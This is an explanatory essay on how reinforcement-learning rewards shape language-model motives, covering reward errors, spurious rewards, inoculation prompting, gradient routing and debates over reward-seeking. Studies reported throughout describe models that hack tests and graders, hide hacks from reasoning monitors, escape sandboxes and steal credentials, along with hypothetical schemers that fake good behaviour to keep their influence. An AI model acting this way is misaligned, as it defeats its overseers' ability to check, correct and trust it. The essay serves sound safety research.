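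The variance of the reward depends on the policy as well as the grader, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may work badly for another. For example, an automatic test for a programming problem can be equally accurate for two models but much more useful for training one of them. If a model passes one time in a thousand, over 99% of groups of eight answers contain no pass and give no update. If it passes half the time, over 99% of groups contain both passes and failures, so they do give an update.

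Razin is also an author of a later paper that sorts reward errors by their effect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policies that choose among a fixed set of answers. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's score inside the network leaves the others alone, that score changes at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

Because of the factor π(y), likely answers move faster than unlikely ones, even if they are worse. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and a bad one 60%, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.205.

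| Answer | Probability | Push with correct rewards | Push if the grader gives the mediocre answer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | +0.008 | +0.0099 |
| Mediocre | 0.39 | +0.115 | −0.0039 |
| Bad | 0.60 | −0.123 | −0.0060 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer gets about 14 times the push of the excellent one and soon dominates. The average reward is then close to 0.5, so the mediocre answer has almost no advantage, and the excellent answer is still so rare that its push is tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, which they call a beneficial error, only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

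A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's initial average, since the policy is moving away from that answer anyway, or if the policy almost never writes that answer. Harmful errors include the familiar kind, where a bad answer gets the top score, and a less obvious kind, where a bad answer gets a middling score and delays progress without ever becoming the policy's most likely answer.

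The proofs cover a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, but the paper also tests the ideas on language models. Giving partial credit for partly correct answers can hurt training when the model is noticeably more likely to write those than fully correct ones. Measures of reward-model quality that account for harm to training usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy, although the correlation could still be weak. As with the simulated bird's bonus for novelty, the most useful reward depends on the learner and can differ from what the designer wants.

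### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and co-workers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several graders and measured the change in its score on a standard set of 500 problems. The score rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, 21.4 points when they rewarded answers at random, and 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer key.

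Random rewards should teach a model nothing, because when the reward does not depend on the answer, the average update is a constant times Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which is zero. The improvement therefore had to come from another part of the procedure. Shao and co-workers pointed to clipping, a limit in GRPO that stops updates from moving a token's probability further once it has changed by about 20% from its starting value. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore sometimes blocks updates that make a likely token less likely but never blocks those that make it more likely, so training on random rewards reinforces behavior that was already common.

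This model often reasoned by writing out computer code, even though it could not run the code, and its answers were more often right when it did so. The share of answers with this kind of reasoning rose from 65% before training to over 90% afterwards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which had different habits, often gained nothing from spurious rewards.

Later work weakened this result. Nikhil Chandak and co-workers argued that the measurements in several such papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, understated the untrained models' ability, and that part of the gain therefore came from learning to present answers properly. Mingqi Wu and co-workers found signs that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its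 performance.

The claim that random rewards teach mathematical reasoning has held up poorly in these tests. The narrower claim that survives is that an update can strengthen behaviour, especially behaviour the model already favours, for reasons unrelated to the information in the reward. A rising score under a given grader therefore does not by itself show that the grader taught the skill.

### What a reward for cheating teaches

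The same reward can strengthen different dispositions, as with the cleaning robot in the opening section. A model rewarded for hard-coding a test's expected output might learn a trick for that kind of test, a general willingness to cheat, or an interest in whatever the grader checks.

Emergent misalignment made it pressing to understand how reward changes a model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. That model learned by copying examples, without reward. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic used environments from the company's real training and found that misalignment can also spread from reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Further training on human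 feedback only partly undid the change, and the model still misbehaved in some contexts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) interprets such results as models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model looked aligned when there was no clear grader and no high score to gain by misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

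*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a 2026 post by Hu, Ward and colleagues, links MacDiarmid's work to behaviours including sabotage of research. Rewarding models for cheating thus seems to have taught them something close to general misconduct in one project and a more focused pursuit of scores in the other. The projects used different models, environments and tests, so the comparison can't show what caused the different results.

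### Inoculation prompting

The policy gradient changes the probability of an answer given a prompt, so the same answer with the same reward can teach the model something different under a different prompt. Inoculation prompting uses this. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks, and they remove it afterwards. In an October 2025 experiment summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained on examples of cheating on tests did not learn to cheat when the training prompts asked for cheating.

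The two-answer network roughly illustrates why this could work. If answer A is cheating, the parameter z has to rise by 5.9 for the model to go from cheating 5% of the time to 95%. If the added instruction already makes the model cheat 95% of the time, z has to rise by only 1.7 to reach 99%. Training has less to change because the instruction already produces most of the cheating. Cheating also no longer goes against the prompt, so training puts less pressure on the model to develop a tendency to ignore instructions.

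According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that the method substantially reduced the spread of misalignment from reward hacking, and Anthropic has used it to train its production models. Dubiński's team tested whether the method removes the misalignment or only hides it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, the trained model seemed aligned on the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These instructions did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

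Another experiment trained models on 90 question-and-answer pairs that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions came with a distinctive formatting request. When later tests included this request, models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly stopped this, and four of ten models never gave that name. But when the same instruction was present at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100%. It was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied a great deal between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only under instructions very close to that prompt.

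Reinforcement learning differs from these experiments because the model learns from answers that it wrote itself. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on them. When given the original instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. In a separate test, models trained on another model's wrong answers were less misaligned when the data included that model's written reasoning, but some misalignment remained.

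The sensitivity seems to depend partly on how the model represents a prompt internally. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the suppressed behaviour returns more strongly when a prompt produces internal activity closer to that of the inoculation context. Similarity of internal activity predicts this effect better than similarity of wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the ordinary wording with an invented token. Every cue containing the token raised misalignment, and cues that negated the instruction often did too.

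A developer who uses inoculation prompting probably gets a model that behaves better in ordinary use, but there is some risk that an unforeseen phrase will bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues consider the method potentially useful despite this risk. If a model learned to cheat under a special prompt, good behaviour on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well on other prompts.

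### Penalties that teach concealment

Subtracting reward for detected cheating, the more obvious remedy, makes that cheating less likely but leaves undetected cheating with an advantage.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with an arithmetic game in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to combine given integers to reach a target number, then submit a solution and a test for it. The grader gave full reward if the solution passed that test, so the model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each integer appears only once, or swapping in an easier problem. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples that left it cheating 4.7% of the time, so that the reward would have some cheating to strengthen.

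With no countermeasure, the model learned to submit empty tests in most of its answers. The researchers then added a monitor that detected only empty tests, and penalised whatever it flagged. The model stopped writing empty tests and instead deleted the rule about integers in about 26% of its answers, which the monitor did not detect. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

In a smaller example, a model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. The faulty reward function gave 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor flagged the first three words but missed "indeed". With a penalty for flagged words, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Once the model stops using the flagged words, a group of four correct answers might contain two plain ones scored 1.0 and two with "indeed" scored 1.1. GRPO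 gives the plain answers a weight of −1 and the others +1, so the 0.1 difference affects training as much as a difference of 1 would.

Google found something similar in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how much the model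 hacked, the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This is the best evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the other run, although it rests on two runs. The designers meant the penalty to discourage cheating, but the update affected every token that contributed to a low score, and leaving out the incriminating words was an easier way to avoid the penalty than solving the problem honestly. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

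Ward and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged and controlling which parameters each update changes. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to the network, one to keep and one to throw away. Both are active while the model writes its answers. If a monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the disposable set, at double strength. Otherwise it changes both. After training, the developers delete the disposable set. Evading the monitor does not increase the model's reward, because the monitor does not affect the reward.

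The method changes GRPO's formula only by leaving flagged answers out of the average. Suppose a group consists of a flagged cheat scored 1, an honest solution scored 1 and two failures scored 0. The average of the unflagged scores is one third, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.5. The honest solution therefore gets a weight of 1.33 and each failure gets −0.67. These weights add up to zero, so the cheat's high score does not distort what the permanent parameters learn. The usual average of 0.5 would have given the honest solution a weight of only 1 and each failure −1. The developers also train the permanent set by itself on a separate group of programming problems where the model cannot cheat in these ways.

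During training, the model with both sets active cheated with empty tests in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the disposable set brought cheating of every kind close to zero, and the model solved clean versions of the problems about 16 percentage points more often than before. When the researchers instead let all answers update both sets and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so deletion alone does not explain the improvement. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating in the same game but did not eliminate it. In a version where only half the prompts allowed cheating, it matched GRAFT.

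Hu and colleagues note that these experiments used small models and simple monitors. In the arithmetic game, the forms of cheating that the monitor missed never became common, perhaps because empty tests remained the easiest way to score. In the toy tasks, sending detected cheating to the disposable parameters suppressed undetected forms too, but the researchers also needed a penalty when they trained the permanent parameters. If a frontier model found a quite different way to cheat that earned reward and that no monitor flagged, it would still learn it in the permanent parameters.

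## Whether training on reward produces agents that want reward

Reward makes some answers more common, but developers can't learn from it why a model gave them. A coding model that passes its tests may be trying to write working code, get a high score, or make sure its developers release it. These motives earn the same reward as long as they lead to the same answers. The motive a model ends up with therefore depends on more than the reward, and people who agree about the mathematics of training disagree about which motive is likely.

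### Developers, training systems and agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes between developers, reinforcement-learning systems and agents, which discussions of AI risk often merge. Developers design and choose training methods. A reinforcement-learning system, in Drexler's sense, is the training machinery that runs agents in environments, records the results and uses an algorithm to produce better agents. In the Atari work, for example, the developers wanted one method that could learn many games, the training system turned scores into parameter updates, and the agent steered Ms. Pac-Man around a maze.

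The training system itself is unlikely to seek reward. It provides reward instead of receiving it, and it uses computing resources to run the agents that collect it. The system doesn't always produce an agent, since researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train the attention mechanism of a vision network and to design the layout of other networks. In a sense, training algorithms compete for developers' approval rather than for reward, and developers consider novelty and promise as well as current performance.

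Whether a trained agent wants reward is a harder question. Drexler points out that modern systems pool the experience of many copies of an agent in parallel. A copy does not learn from its own experience, and it may explore in ways that improve learning but lower its own reward. Drexler also cites the incompatible Atari scores and shaping bonuses as evidence that rewards guide training and "are not sources of value for agents".

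This is a good account of what reward is for, and it doesn't require the agent to value reward. But it cannot establish what a trained network values, because that depends on how the updates have changed the network. The point about pooled experience doesn't establish this either. If a habit of working out what the grader will score highly raises scores across a thousand parallel copies, the shared update strengthens that habit in all of them, whether or not any copy benefits.

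Drexler does not conclude that reinforcement learning is safe. One example in his report is a system with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring it down. Keeping the three levels separate gives developers places to intervene, but developers can also merge them, for instance by letting a system keep learning from reward while it acts in the world.

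### Optimised and optimising

Evolution selected humans for how well they reproduced. Humans are fairly good at it, but few of them care about spreading their genes as such. The AI researcher Vladimir Mikulik observed in 2019 that if they did, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular. Mikulik drew the general point that a system optimised for a result need not itself be optimising for that result. It may pursue something else, as people do, or nothing at all, like a bottle cap, whose shape has been heavily optimised.

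Mikulik's main example is an agent that gets reward for reaching the exit in a series of mazes, where the exit door is always red. The designers then freeze the policy and put the agent in new mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent may head for the door as before, break down and walk into walls, or travel skilfully to the red objects and ignore the door. The last outcome is the most worrying, because the agent has kept its abilities and is using them for the wrong goal. This can happen even though the designers made no mistake in the reward, because reaching the door and reaching something red earned the same amount in every training maze.

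In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal such an agent will learn. They studied over 100 training pipelines in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, then observed the agents in over 250 environments unlike the training ones. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If the door's colour stands out more than its shape, the maze agent will probably pursue other red objects.

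Mikulik also argued, more ambitiously, that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. A policy normally chooses each action without seeing the reward, which only changes the policy afterwards. The conclusion seems too strong, because a policy can choose actions by the reward it predicts even if it never observes any, just as a student can work for an exam mark that nobody has given yet. The argument does show that a policy can pursue reward only through some internal representation of it, which training must produce unless it is already there.

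### Turner's two claims

In 2022 Alex Turner made two claims that readers have often treated as one. He predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to primarily value reward. He also claimed that reward is a schedule for strengthening some of the network's computations and weakening others, not a measure of how good an outcome is.

The purpose designers have for a reward function does not determine what the trained agent will want. Designers might give a maze agent a bonus at every correct turn only to speed up learning, and the agent might still come to want the bonuses. They might instead write a reward function that specifies exactly how good each outcome is, and training might produce an agent that only likes red doors.

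For the prediction, Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The argument that trained agents mostly won't be like this concerns a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin:

1. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it. Early in training, these are computations for recognising rubbish, grasping it and finding the bin.
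2. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and that it could press the button itself. But its decisions still come from computations about rubbish. Training has never strengthened a computation that aims at the button.
3. A robot that can predict the effects of pressing will see that it would turn into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. By its current goals this is a bad outcome, so it stays away from the button.

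Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. The last step resembles the repaired planner that scores future states by its present reward function, and it likewise needs an agent that already has stable goals and some foresight. An agent that happens to press the button early on will press it again, because the update strengthens whatever led to the press. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

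Turner rejects the common reply that because training selects for high reward, it will eventually select agents that aim at reward. He argues that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about it. Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. In the red-door mazes, it selects for reaching doors and for reaching red things just as strongly as for seeking reward. Turner does expect some trained agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as some people have in pleasure.

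The claim that reward is an information signal rather than a utility fits the algorithms well. GRPO discards the scale of each prompt's rewards, and designers add shaping bonuses that they don't value for their own sake. But the claim describes how these algorithms use reward, and reward can also represent utility. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues gives conditions under which summed reward expresses a ranking of outcomes, and a planner such as AIXI uses reward as a utility function. Turner agrees that AIXI would maximise reward but does not think AIXI shows what practical training produces. A note added in 2023 limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of their environment.

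### Planners, search and the long run

That restriction protects less than it appears to. The writer Gwern Branwen objects that a network can learn to plan internally even if its training algorithm contains no planner. Some evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In 2019 Arthur Guez and co-workers at DeepMind trained a network without a built-in planner to play it, and the network solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

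A learned planner must rank its plans by some criterion, and predicted reward would work in every task. Gwern's objection therefore removes one reason to think that networks trained this way cannot pursue reward, but it does not show that they will. A planner trained only on Sokoban could instead rank plans by the number of boxes on targets, which would work equally well in training and require no information about how training works.

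Other systems explicitly search for high reward. Suppose a developer has a language model write 100 answers to each question and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model may not be optimising for the score, but the system selects for it and will pick out strange answers that the reward model overrates. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it is running, but he does not expect a tree search guided by a trained network to optimise reward for its own sake. A chess program built that way searches for high predicted scores, but it only considers moves on the board.

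The most mathematical objection comes from convergence theorems, which guarantee that, under certain conditions, standard algorithms reach a policy that maximises expected return. If pressing the button yields more reward than collecting rubbish, the final policy presses the button, whatever computations came before it. But the theorems typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which no real agent can do because some actions would destroy it.

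How much the agent explores may matter more than whether it converges exactly. Suppose the rubbish robot has a one in a million chance of pressing its button on each attempt at the task. The chance that it presses the button at least once is about 10% in 100,000 attempts and nearly 100% in 10 million. If pressing the button gives ten times as much reward as the rubbish, the update will be large. Turner would reply that a robot that foresees this effect can make its chance of pressing far smaller than one in a million. This is plausible for a single forbidden button, but less so for a coding model, which encounters small opportunities to please the grader in many tasks and has no obvious moment at which to refuse.

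Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, which held that reward-seeking would have to develop early to become an agent's main goal, but that agents early in training know nothing about reward. Humans seem to fit this pattern, since they value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already read about rewards, graders and unit tests when reinforcement learning begins. It can write "the tests probably check only the first case" in its first training episode, and if the answer scores well, the update makes such reasoning more likely. Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

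After this concession, the disagreement is largely about degree. Thoughts about reward can occur at the start of training, and training can strengthen them. How much it strengthens them depends on how often they occur, how much they raise the score, and which other motives would have produced the same answers.

### A causal graph for a coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine these arguments in one framework. They describe a model's decisions as the joint result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. Mallen and Shlegeris use this framework to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains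 a separate part for each motivation.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the causes run like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term results

To work out how strongly training selects for a motivation, one finds the result the motivation aims at on the graph and asks whether achieving it would also raise the model's influence after release. Training selects for aiming at reward because reward alone determines influence in this simple graph. It can also select for aiming at something further along the graph. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future needs to be in use to make them, so it has a reason to earn reward now.

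Suppose a programming problem is scored by ten tests worth one point each, with no reward model. A solution that does what the user asked passes all ten if the tests are correct, but if two of them contain errors, it fails those two.

| What the model is trying to do | Reward if all tests are right | Reward if two tests are wrong | Response to a credible offer of high reward for harmful behaviour |
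|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asked | 10 | 8 | Refuses |
| Get the most reward | 10 | 10 | Accepts |
| Keep its influence after release | 10 | 10 | Refuses, so that developers will not retrain it |

If all the tests are right, the answers get the same score, so the update doesn't favor one motive over another, however long training continues. If two tests are wrong and a group contains one honest answer and three that score 10, GRPO gives the honest answer a weight of −1.73. Training on faulty tests therefore selects against the motive the developers wanted, even if nobody intended to reward cheating.

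The last column describes a test that distinguishes the two undesirable motives. Developers can credibly offer a model high reward for misbehaving. A strict reward-seeker accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away. A model that wants influence declines the reward to avoid exposing itself. An honest model also declines, so the test cannot rule out that a model is seeking influence.

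Whether training strengthens some motives depends on the model's abilities. Developers usually store a copy of each reward in a log file. A model that wants the number in the log to be high might edit the file, but this doesn't change the reward used in training, so the edit doesn't strengthen the motive. If the model can't edit the file, its best plan is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motive.

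### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures

Several kinds of motivation can score as well as possible on this graph. Mallen and Shlegeris use "fitness-seeker" for a model that ultimately wants influence after release or something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers are one example, and models that value being selected for its own sake are another. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple, maximally fit motivations, and not necessarily the most likely one. This weakens arguments on both sides of the older debate. Evidence that a model would not tamper with its own reward signal counts against reward optimisation in Turner's sense, but the model might still care about passing evaluations or looking successful.

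Schemers want some consequence of being selected, such as making paperclips, and seek influence only as a means. They are less perfectly adapted to training than they first appear, because a schemer might copy itself out of the company's computers, do poor work on safety research or make a deal with its developers if it thought this would serve its goal better than staying in use. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity and lose its influence. Scheming does not require a single fixed goal. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, has schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid long-run harm in others.

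A model that understands its training could also try to steer it. If training compared whole policies and copied the best, every policy would spread by earning as much reward as possible. Policy-gradient updates instead strengthen particular computations, so a model might protect a value by earning reward when it acts on that value and forgoing reward when it doesn't. This could lower its total reward.

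The remaining possibility is a mixture of narrower motives that together earn full reward. One motive might be to pass whatever tests exist, and another to write in the style that the reward model scores highly. Some parts of the mixture may be simple rules about actions rather than goals. Mixtures do poorly in unfamiliar environments, because the model has no suitable rule yet. If it can still predict which action would score well, the update strengthens whatever general motive led it to choose that action. But developers may use only a few kinds of grader, and then one motive per grader would be enough.

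These motives would lead to very different behaviour after release. Schemers can be expected to seek long-term power, since it helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep responding to local pressures, which makes them easier to control but not safe. An AI with a mixture of motives might behave much as it did in training, or might have a goal that leads it to seize power when it can.

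Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds the beginnings of fitness-seeking in models that hard-code test cases, train on the test set or play down problems in their work, but describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent. A mixture of narrow habits would also explain these incidents, so they aren't yet strong evidence for fitness-seeking.

### What selection leaves open

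Since several motives are equally fit, predicting which one training will produce also depends on how probable each was before selection. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, where a hypothesis that fits the evidence perfectly can still be improbable if its prior probability was low enough. They call these starting probabilities implicit priors and describe several that favor different motives.

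Current models stay fairly close to what they learned from imitating text. Many probably finish training without ever trying cheats that would have been rewarded. Simplicity may favour a single general motive over a long list of rules. Far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are ways to seek fitness, which favours schemers if training picks among goals more or less at random. Speed favours the opposite result, because a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for a high score. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and a model acting from habit doesn't need to reason about the score either.

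Motives can also change during training. A schemer that earns reward throughout training may lose the parts of its network that determine when to stop pursuing reward, and so become a reward-seeker. Intended motives also have an advantage, because developers describe them clearly and train the model on examples of them.

Nobody knows how to weigh these priors against one another, so the model of behavioural selection does not identify the most likely motive. It is more useful for predicting how a change in training would affect the likelihood of each motive. For example, developers test and inspect an AI model after training, and often train it again, before releasing it. This adds a second route to influence in the graph, and a strict reward-seeker that reveals itself in one of those tests is no longer maximally fit. The same testing also favours AI models that can hide their motives from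 developers.

### Varied training and shared motives

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study how reward-seeking could come to dominate when it starts out very rare. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If reward-seeking reasoning starts out rarer, it can still dominate given enough additional variety. When training variety is plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking reasoning, both on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

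A short calculation gives the same shape. In the simplified policy from the previous section, a behaviour's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose that in each of N environments a model tries some special trick 10% of the time and reasons about reward 0.1% of the time, and that both earn the same when tried. Each trick gets a push only in its own environment. Reward-seeking gets a push in all of them, provided that what the model learns in one carries over fully to the others. It therefore gains on the tricks if

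N × 0.001 > 0.1

which means more than 100 environments. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would take more than 1,000.

The calculation assumes that learning carries over fully. If it carries over only partly, the number needed rises. The calculation also favours any other motive that applies everywhere, such as the wish to do what the user asked, which developers can make much more common than 0.1% before reinforcement learning starts. Variety explains why a general motive might beat a collection of tricks, but explaining why reward-seeking would beat honesty requires errors in the graders.

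*Physics of RL* also considers how quickly a motive lets the agent improve, which the behavioural selection model leaves out. An agent that reasons explicitly about its score may initially be bad at raising it, but find better strategies sooner and apply them in new tasks. Reward-seeking could then overtake a motive that led to more reward at first.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Arguments of this kind become easier to test when the pressure on a trait is a number. Take any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as special-casing the tests or mentioning the grader. Let p be the share of answers that have it, and let R₁ and R₀ be the average rewards of answers with and without it. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies every answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small updates, the probability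 of an answer y changes at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − J]

where J is the average reward. Adding this up over all the answers with the trait gives p × (R₁ − J). Since J = pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, the trait's share changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Biologists know this relation as a case of the Price equation, which describes how a trait's frequency changes under natural selection.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers special-case the tests, and these earn an average reward of 0.8, against 0.5 for the rest. The pressure on special-casing is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. Now suppose the model mentions the grader in 60% of the answers that special-case and 10% of the others, and that mentioning it has no effect on reward. Mentions then occur in 15% of all answers, and those answers earn an average of 0.62, against about 0.51 for the rest. The pressure on mentions is 0.0135, half the pressure on special-casing.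 Mentions become more common because they occur more often in answers that special-case, so their increase during training does not show that they raise reward.

Real networks are more complicated, because answers share parameters and strengthening one changes the probability of others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying such training pressures. The team verified it empirically across different reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. They want measurements to give researchers a shared way to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads, and to help developers act on the cause.

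The grader example shows why the cause matters. If developers correct the tests so that special-casing no longer earns reward, training stops favouring both traits. If they instead penalise mentions of the grader, special-casing still earns as much reward as before, and the model learns to do it without mentioning the grader.

### Choosing rewards for their effects

If a network can learn a goal that differs from its reward function, a perfect reward function does not guarantee that it learns the intended goal. Mikulik divides the work into outer alignment (finding an objective that would be good to pursue) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue it). Mikulik also suggests that developers might skip this division and aim directly for a system with good goals, using reward as one of the tools. Turner goes further and recommends that researchers stop looking for objectives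 that are safe to maximise.

There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on such an objective. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition of reward gaming, examined when a proxy reward is safe, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy's return while lowering the true return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward function supplies its own weights. When every randomised policy is available, some change in these frequencies will raise one return and lower the other, unless the two reward functions rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

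This standard is demanding, since a proxy can fail it and still be useful over the policies that training reaches. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should probably view learned reward functions as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to optimise. A designer who takes this view will stop training when the behaviour is good, even if the score is still rising.

The content of a reward still matters if we treat reward as an aid. In the table of coding motives, two faulty tests were enough to select against honesty. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that would learn the way brains do, has called for a field of reward function design to study which reward functions would give an advanced agent which motives. He is especially worried about rewards that depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its results. Such a reward punishes only the lies that somebody detects,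 so it can teach an agent not to get caught. Humans, by contrast, have innate rewards involving hunger, sex and friendship, and some seem to respond to thoughts, as when a person feels guilty about a plan that nobody else will ever discover. Byrnes hopes to find reward functions that act on machines' motives in a similar way.

A reward that responds to a model's thoughts would be difficult to build. It needs some way of reading them, and penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can teach the model to leave things out. Byrnes is also concerned mainly with agents that keep learning throughout their lives, so the proposal may transfer poorly to a language model that developers train and then freeze. The basic complaint is still fair, because developers choose most rewards for the behaviour they produce in training and have little theory of the motives that come with it.

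Developers can also influence which motives are available for reward to strengthen. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. If a model nearly always starts a task by considering what the user needs, rewards from a correct grader will mostly strengthen that habit. Inoculation prompting works on a related principle, by giving the model an innocent explanation for behaviour that would otherwise have come from a bad motive.

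Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, considers how removing a model's knowledge of training and oversight, so that it thinks less about its score, could backfire. Current score-seeking models tend to follow automatic graders to the letter, but seem to pay somewhat more attention to a task's purpose when a person is judging. If a model could no longer tell automatic graders from people, training might teach it to follow everyone's instructions to the letter. Puria does not think this is the most likely outcome, and would probably still support removing a model's knowledge of the particular tests it will face.

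## What experiments show about language models and reward

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to get a high grade acts just like a model trying to do the task. Højmark and colleagues give two older examples of systems that scored well in training for the wrong reasons. A game-playing agent had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. A program for finding pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image.

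An experimenter can move the coin to see what the game-playing agent is pursuing. The equivalent test for a language model is to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the user wants, and see which the model follows. This is harder because the model can work out from what it reads that the conflict is a test, and may then do whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

### Rewriting the reward function

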